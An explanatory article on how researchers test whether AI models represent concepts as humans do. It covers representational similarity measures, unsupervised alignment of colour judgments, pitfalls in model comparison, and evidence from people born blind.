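# Checking whether an AI understands the world as humans do without human senses or a human brain

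## What does it mean to check that an AI understands the world as people do?

Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and philosophy study whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand the world as people do. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions and hold a conversation. Such a model may answer as a person would but represent the world differently, because it learned without a human body and runs on something very unlike a human brain.

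A language model can correctly report that a rose smells sweet, that its petals are soft and its thorns prick, and that people give roses to lovers and lay them on graves, although the model has never smelled a rose. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) begin by asking whether anyone could fully represent "flower" without smelling a rose or touching a daisy's petals. According to theories of grounded cognition, such physical experience is integral to the concept. But in studies of artificial networks without bodies, and of people blind from birth, learners formed rich concepts from language alone. The field "remains deeply divided" on whether a model that draws the right inferences from a text can also understand it, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

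Some of that division comes from the word "understands". People use it to make at least five different claims, and each requires different evidence that the model means the same thing by "rose" as a person does.

### Five claims in one word

The least demanding claim is that the model gives the same answers as people. For example, it attributes thorns to roses and rates a rose as more fragrant than a brick. This is easy to test, but a model could do it while working very differently inside. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated how natural sentences sound, sometimes after seeing an image. Without an image, the best model's ratings were close to the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. Seeing an image first moved the models' ratings towards the middle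 of the scale but had little of this effect on people. Jang and colleagues suggest that people filter out the image when they judge the sentence, whereas the model keeps it as part of the context.

A stronger claim is that the model judges the same things to be similar as people do. Most people would say a rose is more similar to a tulip than to a brick. Xu and colleagues give the example of pasta, which may score high on smell, as roses do, but which people group with noodles because of how it looks and tastes. Research on representational alignment mainly studies this kind of agreement. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. An earlier version of that survey (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) cites work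 in which image-recognition models that performed better often matched human judgments worse, so better performance does not guarantee alignment.

Two systems can also agree that roses and tulips are alike for different reasons, one because of petals and scent, the other because both words turn up near "bouquet" and "vase". A further claim is therefore that the model uses the same features as people do for the same purposes, such as scent to judge whether a flower is fresh and thorns to decide how to hold it. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore made the underlying point against Paul Churchland, who wanted to base a theory of meaning on similarity. They argue that things that are similar but not identical are similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. For example, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it looks much like the same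 landscape without one, and tigers rely on that resemblance to catch prey.

Another thing to check is whether the AI's words are connected to the things they name. A gardener's word "rose" is connected to roses the gardener has seen and pruned, and could go out and pick. This connection, whether through perception, action or some other route, is called grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a beginner trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. On this view, a model could match people in its answers, similarities and features and still have no contact with roses. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires this kind of contact.

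The last claim is that the model has the same experience. Discussions of this claim usually start from the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech, memory and action, and phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) uses the distinction to argue that there is more to experience than having information available. A model might be able to use the fact that roses smell sweet for every purpose without experiencing any smell. Asking the model does not help much, because "I feel anxious" has the form of an introspective report whatever produces the sentence. The doubt is far older than computers, since John Locke considered whether anyone could find out that two people see colours differently.

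Most tests use question sets and rating tasks to check answers, compare how two systems arrange the same items to check similarities, or experiment on a model's internal activity to look for the features it uses. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a related distinction between functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and human-like understanding, which is embodied and experiential. It argues that language models have rich internal representations but lack human-like understanding. Neither a high nor a low score on a test of functional understanding can settle whether they lack it. Someone who reports that a model has a human-like concept of a rose has usually shown that the model and people agree in answers or in similarities. Claims about contact with roses or about experience need separate arguments.

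### What goes into a model

A text-only model is trained on text without images, sound or other sensor data, and unlike a human reader, it receives that text as numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. According to Google's Firebase documentation, a token in the company's Gemini models is about four characters long, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The number for "rose" contains no information about what a rose is. Anything the model learns about roses comes from learning to predict which tokens follow which others. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

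Many current models are multimodal, meaning that they are trained on text along with images, sound or other data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts text and images but not audio or video, while Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists all four. Pictures and recordings also become tokens before the model processes them. In an interview covered by PPC Land's *Google reveals Gemini multimodal advances in July 2025 podcast*, a member of the Gemini team acknowledged that converting an image inherently loses some of the information in it.

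Smell, taste and touch are missing from these lists, and so is interoception, the sense of the body's own state, such as hunger or a racing heart. Models made for robots do not obviously add these senses. Google DeepMind (2026) lists text, images, video and audio as inputs for Gemini Robotics ER 2, which reasons about physical scenes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* also converts vision and language into motor control. A robot that runs it can close its fingers on a stem, which no chatbot can do, but seeing the stem in its grip does not let it feel a thorn.

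Engineers could in principle remove these limits by turning the readings of a chemical or pressure sensor into tokens as well. But those readings would differ from those of a human nose or fingertip, so researchers would still have to check whether a concept learned from them matches the human one.

### From an input to a list of numbers

To look past a model's answers, researchers examine its internal activity, and this consists of numbers. The model swaps each token for a list of numbers, often thousands of them, whose values were adjusted during training. The list then passes through a series of layers. A layer is a set of simple units, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. In a basic layer the whole step is

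h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b a list of fixed offsets and f a simple rule, for example one that turns any negative result into zero. Suppose that the incoming list is (4, 1), the offsets are zero, and the layer has two units. A unit with weights 3 and −1 produces 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11. A unit with weights −1 and 5 produces −1 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 1. The layer passes on (11, 1). These outputs are the layer's activations for that input, and the next layer treats them as its own input.

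Language models add a step that mixes in information from neighbouring tokens. So the list for "rose" in "a red rose" ends up different from the list for "rose" in "she rose from her chair", although both began as the same token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that might come next.

A pattern of activations counts as a representation when it stands for something and later processing uses it. If an activation rises whenever the text is about flowers but no later processing depends on it, the activation carries information about flowers without representing them for the model.

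The obvious check would be to line up the activations of two systems and see whether they agree. It fails, and a toy example shows why. Suppose that two networks, A and B, each have two units and produce these activations for three words:

| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| rose | (11, 1) | (8, 9) |
| tulip | (11, 6) | (4, 12) |
| hammer | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The individual values in the two networks have little in common. The first unit of A gives both flowers the same value, and no unit of B does that. But if each word's pair of values is plotted as a point, the distances between the words are the same in both networks. Rose is 5 from tulip and 10 from hammer, and tulip is about 11.2 from hammer. B's points are A's points, turned and shifted. A later layer with suitable weights could undo the turn and the shift and produce the same output, so B's arrangement loses no information.

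Real networks differ for this sort of reason. Training usually starts from random weights, and which unit ends up doing which job is largely an accident. Two models may also have different numbers of units, so their units can't all be paired one to one. Comparison is far easier inside a single model built for it. Google (2026), in its release notes for developers, describes an embedding model (one whose output is the list of numbers itself) that maps text, images, video and audio into one space. The list for a photograph can then be compared directly with the list for a caption, whereas a person and a language model share no space that would allow such a comparison.

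One way around the problem is to compare relations between items, as with the distances above. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes a table of dissimilarities between items as a summary that leaves out the roles of individual neurons. This is useful because individual brains have quirks that don't affect what they compute.

### The human side of the comparison

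Neuroscience has no complete, agreed account of how a brain represents a rose, so researchers cannot check a model against one. Even where in the brain a sentence is understood remains an open question. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) argues that the brain's language system builds only a shallow representation of meaning, and that deeper understanding requires it to export information to other systems. Precise hypotheses are still needed, according to the paper, about when this export happens and whether the information goes out widely or to particular destinations. Researchers also have no settled view of what would count as a match between a model and a brain. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams lists what it means for two neural systems to be similar among the field's unanswered questions, and notes that for a long time researchers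 could not record enough neurons in individual mammals to make proper comparisons.

Comparing an AI model with a human brain is difficult because nobody fully understands either one. Researchers with access to a model's weights can read every activation exactly, but they still have to work out what the activations represent. In a brain, they can record only part of the activity, and the recordings are noisy and also need interpreting.

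"As people do" is also imprecise, because people may differ in how they understand the world. Muttenthaler and colleagues point to long-running research on whether people of different cultures and languages represent the world differently, and on whether children's concepts change so much as they grow up that the earlier ones don't correspond to those of adults. Psychologists have mostly studied these questions by inferring what people represent from how they behave, a method that also works well for machines. It also suggests judging a model by how closely people agree with one another, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. A model that differs from one person no more than a second person does has passed a reasonable test of likeness in whatever the test measured.

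### Why a hidden difference matters

People instruct models in human words and judge the results by human concepts. Suppose someone tells a household robot to throw out any food that has gone off. People often judge this by smell, but a robot that can't smell might go by the date on the label and visible mould. The two methods give the same result for most of the food in a refrigerator, so an owner who watched for a week could reasonably conclude that the robot knows what "gone off" means. If a carton of milk then turned sour two days before its date, the robot would keep it. It would still be following the instruction without malfunctioning, but with a concept of "gone off" that had differed from the owner's from the start.

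In natural language inference, a system has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Lappin's survey reports that language models' agreement with the expected answers is high on test sets that resemble their training data but falls quickly on sets that do not. Lappin takes this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. Stronger models may well close such gaps, since broader training turns new cases into familiar ones, but this would be little evidence of how they handle cases that remain new.

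A model whose concepts differ from ours may still be excellent at its task. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a study of learning from few examples in which models with very high and very low alignment to people could both generalise from much less data than models in between. These differences in concepts do make a model harder to supervise, because a supervisor tests the cases that come to mind, which are mostly those that people already distinguish with their own concepts.

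## How can two systems with different senses be compared?

A person's sense of smell and a language model's activations have no signal in common, so a researcher can't compare them directly. But the researcher can test separately whether each one places a rose closer to a tulip than to a hammer, and then compare the results. Most methods for comparing people, animals and machines work this way, using distances like those between the words in the toy networks A and B.

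### From monkeys and people to machines

Sucholutsky and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970 psychology paper by Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman on "second-order isomorphism", a match between two sets of relations. Neuroscientists took it up because, to test a computer model against a brain recording, they first had to decide which unit of the model corresponded to which channel of the recording. They had the same problem when comparing two people, two species or two kinds of scanner. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing the systems' dissimilarity matrices instead of comparing their activity patterns directly. A system's dissimilarity matrix is a table of how differently that system represents each pair of items.

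Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) applied this across species in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*. They showed the same 92 pictures of objects to two monkeys and four people. In the monkeys, electrodes recorded 674 single neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. In the people, the team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and selected the 316 voxels in that region that responded most to pictures. The team could not match individual neurons across the species, just as one cannot match individual units across two networks.

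Across the 4,186 possible pairs of the 92 pictures, the monkey and human dissimilarities had a correlation of 0.49. Both species separated animate from inanimate objects, and both grouped faces closely together. This broad division did not explain all of the agreement, since the correlation was 0.66 among pictures of humans alone and 0.20 among inanimate objects. Among human faces there was almost no correlation (−0.05). The researchers suggest that each species may represent the faces of its own kind in a special way, but there were only 12 pictures of human faces, so they could have missed a weak correlation. The pictures that matched worst were an eggplant and the back of a head, the only two that the human participants had described as ambiguous.

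The method can therefore show where two systems agree and where they differ, even when the data come from different instruments. In *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, Ramirez (2026) objects that researchers often treat combining results across instruments and species as a principle when it is a heuristic. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, while an electrode picks up one, so the equipment could account for some of the disagreement between monkeys and people, and some of the agreement.

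### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) begins with a set of items that both systems can take in, possibly in different forms. A person may smell a lemon while a language model reads the word "lemon". The researcher then measures how dissimilar each pair of items is within each system. A common measure for activity patterns is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns. According to MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, this gives 0 for a perfect correlation, 1 for none and 2 for exactly opposite patterns. For people's behaviour, the researcher can use direct ratings, count how often people confuse two items, or time how long they take to choose between them. Finally, the researcher correlates the two lists of dissimilarities, usually by rank, because a rating scale from 0 to 7 and a distance between activations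 have different units.

Four objects give six pairs. In the made-up example below, rank 1 marks the most similar pair.

| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose–tulip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rose–lemon | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| tulip–lemon | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| lemon–hammer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| rose–hammer | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| tulip–hammer | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The Spearman rank correlation is

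ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference in rank for a pair and m is the number of pairs. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

This apparently strong agreement is weaker evidence than six separate observations would be, because the six pairs come from four objects and each object appears in three pairs. Kriegeskorte's team handled this problem by shuffling the labels of the pictures 10,000 times and counting how often a shuffled table matched as well as the real one. Four objects have only 24 possible orders, and two of them give a correlation of 0.89 or more, so a model with these distances and randomly assigned labels would do at least this well about 8% of the time. The test is far more demanding with 92 pictures.

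### Three other measures, and what each one ignores

Any single score leaves something out. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) mentions a review that lists more than thirty ways to measure representational similarity. Three of them, besides RSA, are often used to compare models with people.

In each case, let X be a table with one row per item and one column per unit of the first system, and let Y be the same kind of table for the second. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from its entries, which removes any constant shift. The symbol ‖ ‖ means the size of a table, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

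Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA. Where RSA uses distances, CKA uses dot products: multiply two items' activations unit by unit and add up the results. Doing this for every pair of items gives one table K for the first system and another, L, for the second. In the simplest version,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing neural networks and found that it could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights.

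Procrustes distance asks for an actual overlay. The researcher turns or mirrors one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other and measures the gap that remains:

d = min ‖X − YQ‖

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. In this form the distance depends on how large the activations are overall. A version that measures an angle does not, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains.

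Linear predictivity permits much more adjustment. It allows any weighted sum of one system's units as a prediction of each unit in the other:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

B contains the weights, which the researcher fits on some items and should then test on others. Many studies use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that the model fits less of the noise.

The toy networks show how these measures differ. B was a turned and shifted copy of A. Suppose a third network, C, is the same as A except that its first unit is ten times weaker, so that rose is (1.1, 1), tulip (1.1, 6) and hammer (0.1, 1). Rose is still 5 from tulip but is now 1 from hammer instead of 10, so a person who thought like C would group roses with hammers.

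| Measure | A and B | A and C | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distances, ranked) | 1 | 0.5 | shifts, rotations, reflections, overall size, and anything else that keeps the distances in order |
| CKA | 1 | 0.49 | shifts, rotations, reflections, overall size |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 6.7 | shifts, rotations, reflections |
| Linear predictivity of A | 1 | 1 | also any reversible stretching or mixing of the predicting network's units, and any extra information in them |

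Linear predictivity gives C a perfect score because a regression only has to multiply its first unit by ten. It is the only one of the four measures that depends on which system is predicted from which. A network that kept only the first unit of A would be easy to predict from A, but A could not be fully predicted from that network.

Kornblith and colleagues argue against treating A and C as equivalent, even though a later layer could undo the stretch. During training, a network learns first along the directions in its activity where the data vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large directions. The relative size of a feature is therefore a real property of the network. They also prove that a measure which ignores every reversible linear change gives the same score to every system with at least as many units as there are items, which makes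 it useless for comparing such systems. The toy example has this problem, because a regression with two units and an adjustable offset can fit any values for three words. A fourth word would be needed to test whether the fit meant anything.

The right measure depends on the claim. Harvey and colleagues connect geometry with use by imagining a later stage that reads some property off each system with a weighted sum. They show that linear CKA is the average agreement between the best such readouts over random properties, including many that neither system would ever need. Procrustes distance is stricter, because a small distance guarantees similar readouts but the reverse does not hold. A measure that registers the difference between A and C seems better for testing whether a model groups things as people do. Linear predictivity is more suitable for testing whether the model has the information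 at all.

The choice of comparison method can reverse a result. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) compared image networks with fMRI recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. On the same 501 voxels of one participant, an untrained network scored 0.028 higher than a trained one under RSA and 0.029 lower under ridge regression. The study tested four explanations for the conflict and found support for none. Both differences had the same direction in two more participants, though one of them had hardly any usable signal. The differences are tiny, and the analysis was exploratory.

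Theoretical work gives some reasons to expect such conflicts. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), RSA depends on how many units carry the same feature, and activity that is irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison, so two networks that do the same job can have very different dissimilarity matrices. Once the irrelevant activity is removed, RSA and ridge regression scores rise and fall together. However, the theory applies to networks that do well on hard tasks, so it does not cover untrained ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested small networks that had each learned to output two features of differing difficulty. Networks that output the same two features should come out most alike, but RSA could mislead because some features accounted for much more of a network's activity than others. *Deep convolutional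 neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) draws the philosophical conclusion from cases like these that different measures identify different mechanisms as the shared one, and that nothing determines which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects.

### Matching items without their labels

All of these measures depend on the assumption that the model's "rose" corresponds to the human "rose". In the four-object example, swapping the labels "rose" and "tulip" in the model's column changes its ranks to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which match the human ranks perfectly. (This is the second of the two orders that passed the shuffling test.) Judged by relations alone, the model's "rose" corresponds to the human "tulip", which the correlation of 0.89 does not show.

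Unsupervised alignment looks for the matching instead of assuming it. Sucholutsky and colleagues credit Goldstone and Rogosky with an early method of this kind in 2002. A common one today is Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which searches for the assignment of items that best preserves their distances:

GWD = min Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of items i and j in one system, and D′ₖₗ is that of items k and l in the other. Γᵢₖ is how much of item i the method assigns to item k. The total discrepancy grows whenever two items far apart in one system are assigned to two items close together in the other. If the ranks in the example served as distances, the assignment with the smallest discrepancy, zero, would pair people's rose with the model's tulip and people's tulip with the model's rose. The researcher would then check the labels and find two of the four objects correctly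 matched, a matching rate of 50%.

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 93 colours. They had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who scored pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs on the same scale and averaged five runs. The GPT-4 result is for the March 2023 version, which OpenAI replaced long ago.

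The models did not see the colours but received each one as a hexadecimal code, such as #FF0000, in which three pairs of digits give the amounts of red, green and blue. A model might therefore have produced its ratings by simple arithmetic on the digits. To check this, the researchers included two standard colour spaces that a few lines of code can compute. RGB uses the distance between the three amounts directly, while LAB and its standard formula for colour difference are designed to follow human perception. The search for the best assignment can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times with varied settings and random starting points, and kept the result that fit best. They used the labels only afterwards, to count the matches.

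| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 scores only slightly higher than LAB on correlation, but it matches 85 of the 93 colours correctly, while LAB matches 4. Random guessing would match about 1%. A correlation can be high because two systems agree that reds differ from blues, even if they disagree about how the reds relate to one another. Kawakita and colleagues cite a case in which the correlation was 0.95 but the alignment of individual items failed completely. The poor result for RGB makes it unlikely that GPT-4 just subtracted the digits.

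One weakness of the matching rate is that it counts a near miss the same as a large error. GPT-3.5 matched only 11 colours, but most of its errors landed on a similar colour, whereas those of LAB did not. The method would also work poorly on items that were all equally far apart, because every assignment would fit equally well. It works on colours because the distances between them are uneven enough to tell each colour from the others.

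*Is my "red" your "red"?*, an earlier study from the same group, supports the method with human data. Using only similarity ratings, the method correctly aligned groups of people with typical colour vision with one another, but it did not align colour-blind people with them. GPT-4, which received only colour codes, matched typical viewers far better than colour-blind people did, even though colour-blind people do see colours. The ratings must therefore reflect, at least in large part, something that a system can learn without looking. It is uncertain how much GPT-4 learned from text, since its training may have included images. A version that took colour patches as input gave similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate.

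GPT-4's ratings are also answers to questions, and the researchers could not inspect its activations, so they leave open whether its internal representation of colour resembles ours. They also note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the model presumably learned mostly from English, which may have improved the match. Even a perfect alignment would not settle the philosophical question of whether a shared structure is enough for a shared meaning.

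### Why a better fit can identify the wrong model

To find out which of several models comes closest to representing things as people do, researchers can fit each model to human data and pick the one that best predicts new data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this method picks the right model when the right model is already known.

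They used the THINGS odd-one-out task. Participants see three photographs, drawn from a set of 1,854 objects, and choose the one that fits least. The task avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways, and it has produced 4.7 million responses. A model can take the same test. If S is the similarity it assigns to each pair of images, its probability of choosing a as the odd one out of a, b and c is

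p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T))

where T controls how random the choices are. For example, if rose and tulip have a similarity of 2, both have a similarity of 0 to hammer, and T is 1, then the model picks the hammer about 79% of the time.

A researcher can compute the similarities directly from the model's activations, or first multiply the activations by a table of adjustable weights, chosen to best reproduce the human answers. For a model with 1,000 units in its final layer, the full table has a million weights. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments, and more flexible fitting always improved the predictions. With the full table, several models came close to the human ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

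That alone does not show that the method fails, because several models could be equally good. So they simulated participants by using one fitted model to generate artificial answers. To measure how variable people's answers are, they used a set of 1,000 triplets that 30 participants had each judged. One person's choice agreed with the majority of the others 67.8% of the time, and they tuned T until the model's answers were equally variable. They then reset all 20 models, including the one that had generated the answers, and compared how well each predicted them. If the method works, the model that generated the answers should predict them best. They repeated this for each of the 20 models with 30 random samples, giving 600 simulations for each amount of data.

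Random guessing would pick the right model 5% of the time. The method picked it in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, and in fewer than half with 100,000, which is typical of a small experiment. Even with 4.2 million triplets, its accuracy stayed below 80%, and adding ten more models lowered that to about 70%. The method was right only 73.7% of the time on the easier question of what kind of training the winning model had received (supervised, unsupervised, or on images paired with text).

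The mistakes followed a pattern. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often ranked first on data that another model had produced. Four of the 20 models ranked below second, on average, on their own data. Differences in the number of weights did not cause the mistakes, since recovery did not improve when the researchers cut every model down to 500 features.

The toy networks help explain what went wrong. Suppose people group things as A does. C groups them differently, but fitting can multiply C's first unit by ten, which makes its predictions the same as A's. This improves the prediction by removing the difference that the comparison was meant to find. In Avitan and Golan's large-scale test, fitting pulled all 20 models towards the same human-like arrangement of the images. The method tended to miss models that started far from this arrangement and needed a large correction. When such a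 model generates the data, its correction has to be estimated again from a limited number of noisy answers. A rival that started closer to people needs a smaller correction, so it can end up predicting those answers better. Models whose fitted features spread over many dimensions were also harder to recover.

Evaluating the models without any fitting would avoid this problem, but they then predict human choices much less accurately. Some adjustment is also reasonable because people differ from one another, and a model could process images as humans do without giving every feature exactly the same weight. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, each increase in flexibility improved predictive accuracy but made the correct model harder to identify.

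The simulations' exact percentages apply only to these models and this task. Scores for predicting brain recordings often involve similar fitting, but the recordings are a different kind of data, so the simulations cannot show how bad the problem is there. The simulations were easier than a real study in one respect, because the candidates always included the right model. In a real study the right model is the human mind, which is never one of the candidates.

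### How hidden cues can produce a high score

Some difficulties remain even without the fitting. Fodor and Lepore's point that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which, also applies to whole tables of distances. Suppose one system sorts objects by shininess and another by shape. If the test set contains balloons, light bulbs and dogs, the two will largely agree, because balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, and dogs are neither. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and calls such agreement a mimic effect. The agreement results from the choice of objects, and it could vanish with a different set.

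They then built systems that they knew used different methods. One image network learned to classify ordinary photographs in ten categories. Others learned from copies of the photographs with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These networks relied entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and close to chance without it. When the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the first network's distances between categories, the RSA score between the first network and a pixel-trained one was almost as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to those distances.

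The same trick worked in comparisons with brains. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. For the human comparison, Dujmović and colleagues used the 92 pictures and the fMRI data from the 2008 study. Without consulting the brain data, they placed the pixels for animate things near one another and did the same for faces. That placement alone was enough for the pixel network to match the fMRI data as well as the normal network did.

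The human comparison is harder to dismiss than the experiments with patches. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches, and ordinary photographs have no such marks, but the human comparison needed only the usual hierarchy of categories. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a system that used any one of these features would produce roughly the same table. A shorter paper on the problem, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that such confounds probably exist in the image sets behind published results. Nobody has shown that they account for those results, and they are difficult to find in natural photographs because so many features must be ruled out.

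Unsupervised alignment does not solve this problem either, because two different features that produce the same distances will also align. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* recommends Gromov-Wasserstein distance for a somewhat different purpose, as an additional check, because it finds that standard measures cannot distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks that merely produce the same combined output.

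### Controls for a reported score

Suppose a team asks a language model and a group of people to rate how similar various foods smell, and the model's ratings correlate with the people's at 0.70. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. If the average ratings from one half of the group correlate with those from the other half at 0.72, the model matches people about as closely as the data allow. If the two halves correlate at 0.95, the model fails to capture much of what people agree on.

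The team also needs to know what a system with no concept of smell would score. Shuffling the names of the foods gives the chance level, and an untrained network gives another baseline, which matters because chance agreement can grow with the size of a model. A better test is to compare the model with a simple alternative, as RGB was for colour. Here it could be a program given only the groups the foods belong to, such as fruit, meat and dairy. If it scored 0.65, most of the model's score would require no knowledge of smell beyond these groups. The team could then check for agreement within the groups, such as whether the model orders the cheeses as people do.

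The foods need to be chosen as carefully as the statistics. Lemons and limes smell alike, but they also look and taste alike and appear in the same recipes. More informative pairs would separate these features, such as a banana and a banana-flavoured sweet, which smell similar and look different, or vanilla ice cream and mashed potato, which can look similar and smell different. Dujmović and colleagues recommend experiments that vary one feature at a time, and items on which rival models make opposite predictions. Avitan and Golan also suggest using such items, because distinguishing two models can then take far fewer judgments than with a random sample.

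If the team adjusted the model to fit the ratings, it should test the adjusted model on foods not used in the fitting and report the unadjusted score next to the adjusted one. If it also claims that this model is more human-like than others, it should simulate data from each model and check that its method can identify which model produced them. It should choose the measure before seeing the results, for a reason that fits the claim, and add at least one other measure that ignores different things.

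Dujmović and colleagues ask researchers to write that two systems have similar representational geometries, meaning similar patterns of distances, and to avoid general statements that the systems are similar. The team in the food example could report that the model's ratings put these foods in nearly the same order of likeness as people's do, but not that the model knows what the foods smell like.

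## What do people who lack a sense know about what it reveals?

People born blind learn about colour much as a text-only model does, from what other people say and write. In most other ways they resemble sighted people. They have the same kind of body, share the same culture and learn language the same way as children. If blind and sighted people answer a question about colour differently, the missing sense is therefore a likely cause. A model differs from people in so many ways that the causes of its errors are much harder to identify.

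### Locke's blind man

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that words could not give a blind person the idea of a colour. He thought words could convey a complex idea to a listener who already had the simpler ideas that make it up, so a blind person who had handled solid things could learn from a description what a statue is. But he thought the idea of a colour had no simpler parts to describe, so a person could get it only by seeing the colour. He told of a studious blind man who said he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

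Locke meant the blind man's comparison of scarlet to the sound of a trumpet to seem absurd, but many sighted people have made it too. Spence and Di Stefano (2026), in *Aligning sensations*, call it by far the most common pairing of a colour with an instrument's sound, and find it in Kandinsky and Oscar Wilde. Later writers may have picked it up from Locke, but Spence and Di Stefano also consider that people may make the comparison because scarlet and trumpet blasts are both rousing. A blind man could have learned that scarlet is rousing from the way people talk about it. Similarly, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from early in life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

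### Animals, bananas and polar bears

On Locke's view, a blind person could memorise single facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would have no deeper understanding of colour. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found something closer to the reverse.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. They then compared the two groups' similarity tables by rank correlation, as in RSA. The tables correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink or grey animals, but blind people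 did not.

Blind and sighted people agreed best about animals' shape, the property that is hardest to put into words. Kim and colleagues judged how hard each property is to describe by looking at how sighted people labelled their piles. Their colour labels were short and nearly everyone used the same ones, while their shape labels were long and varied. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have differed most from sighted people on shape. The researchers conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings, but someone who knows that an animal is a bear can work out little about its colour.

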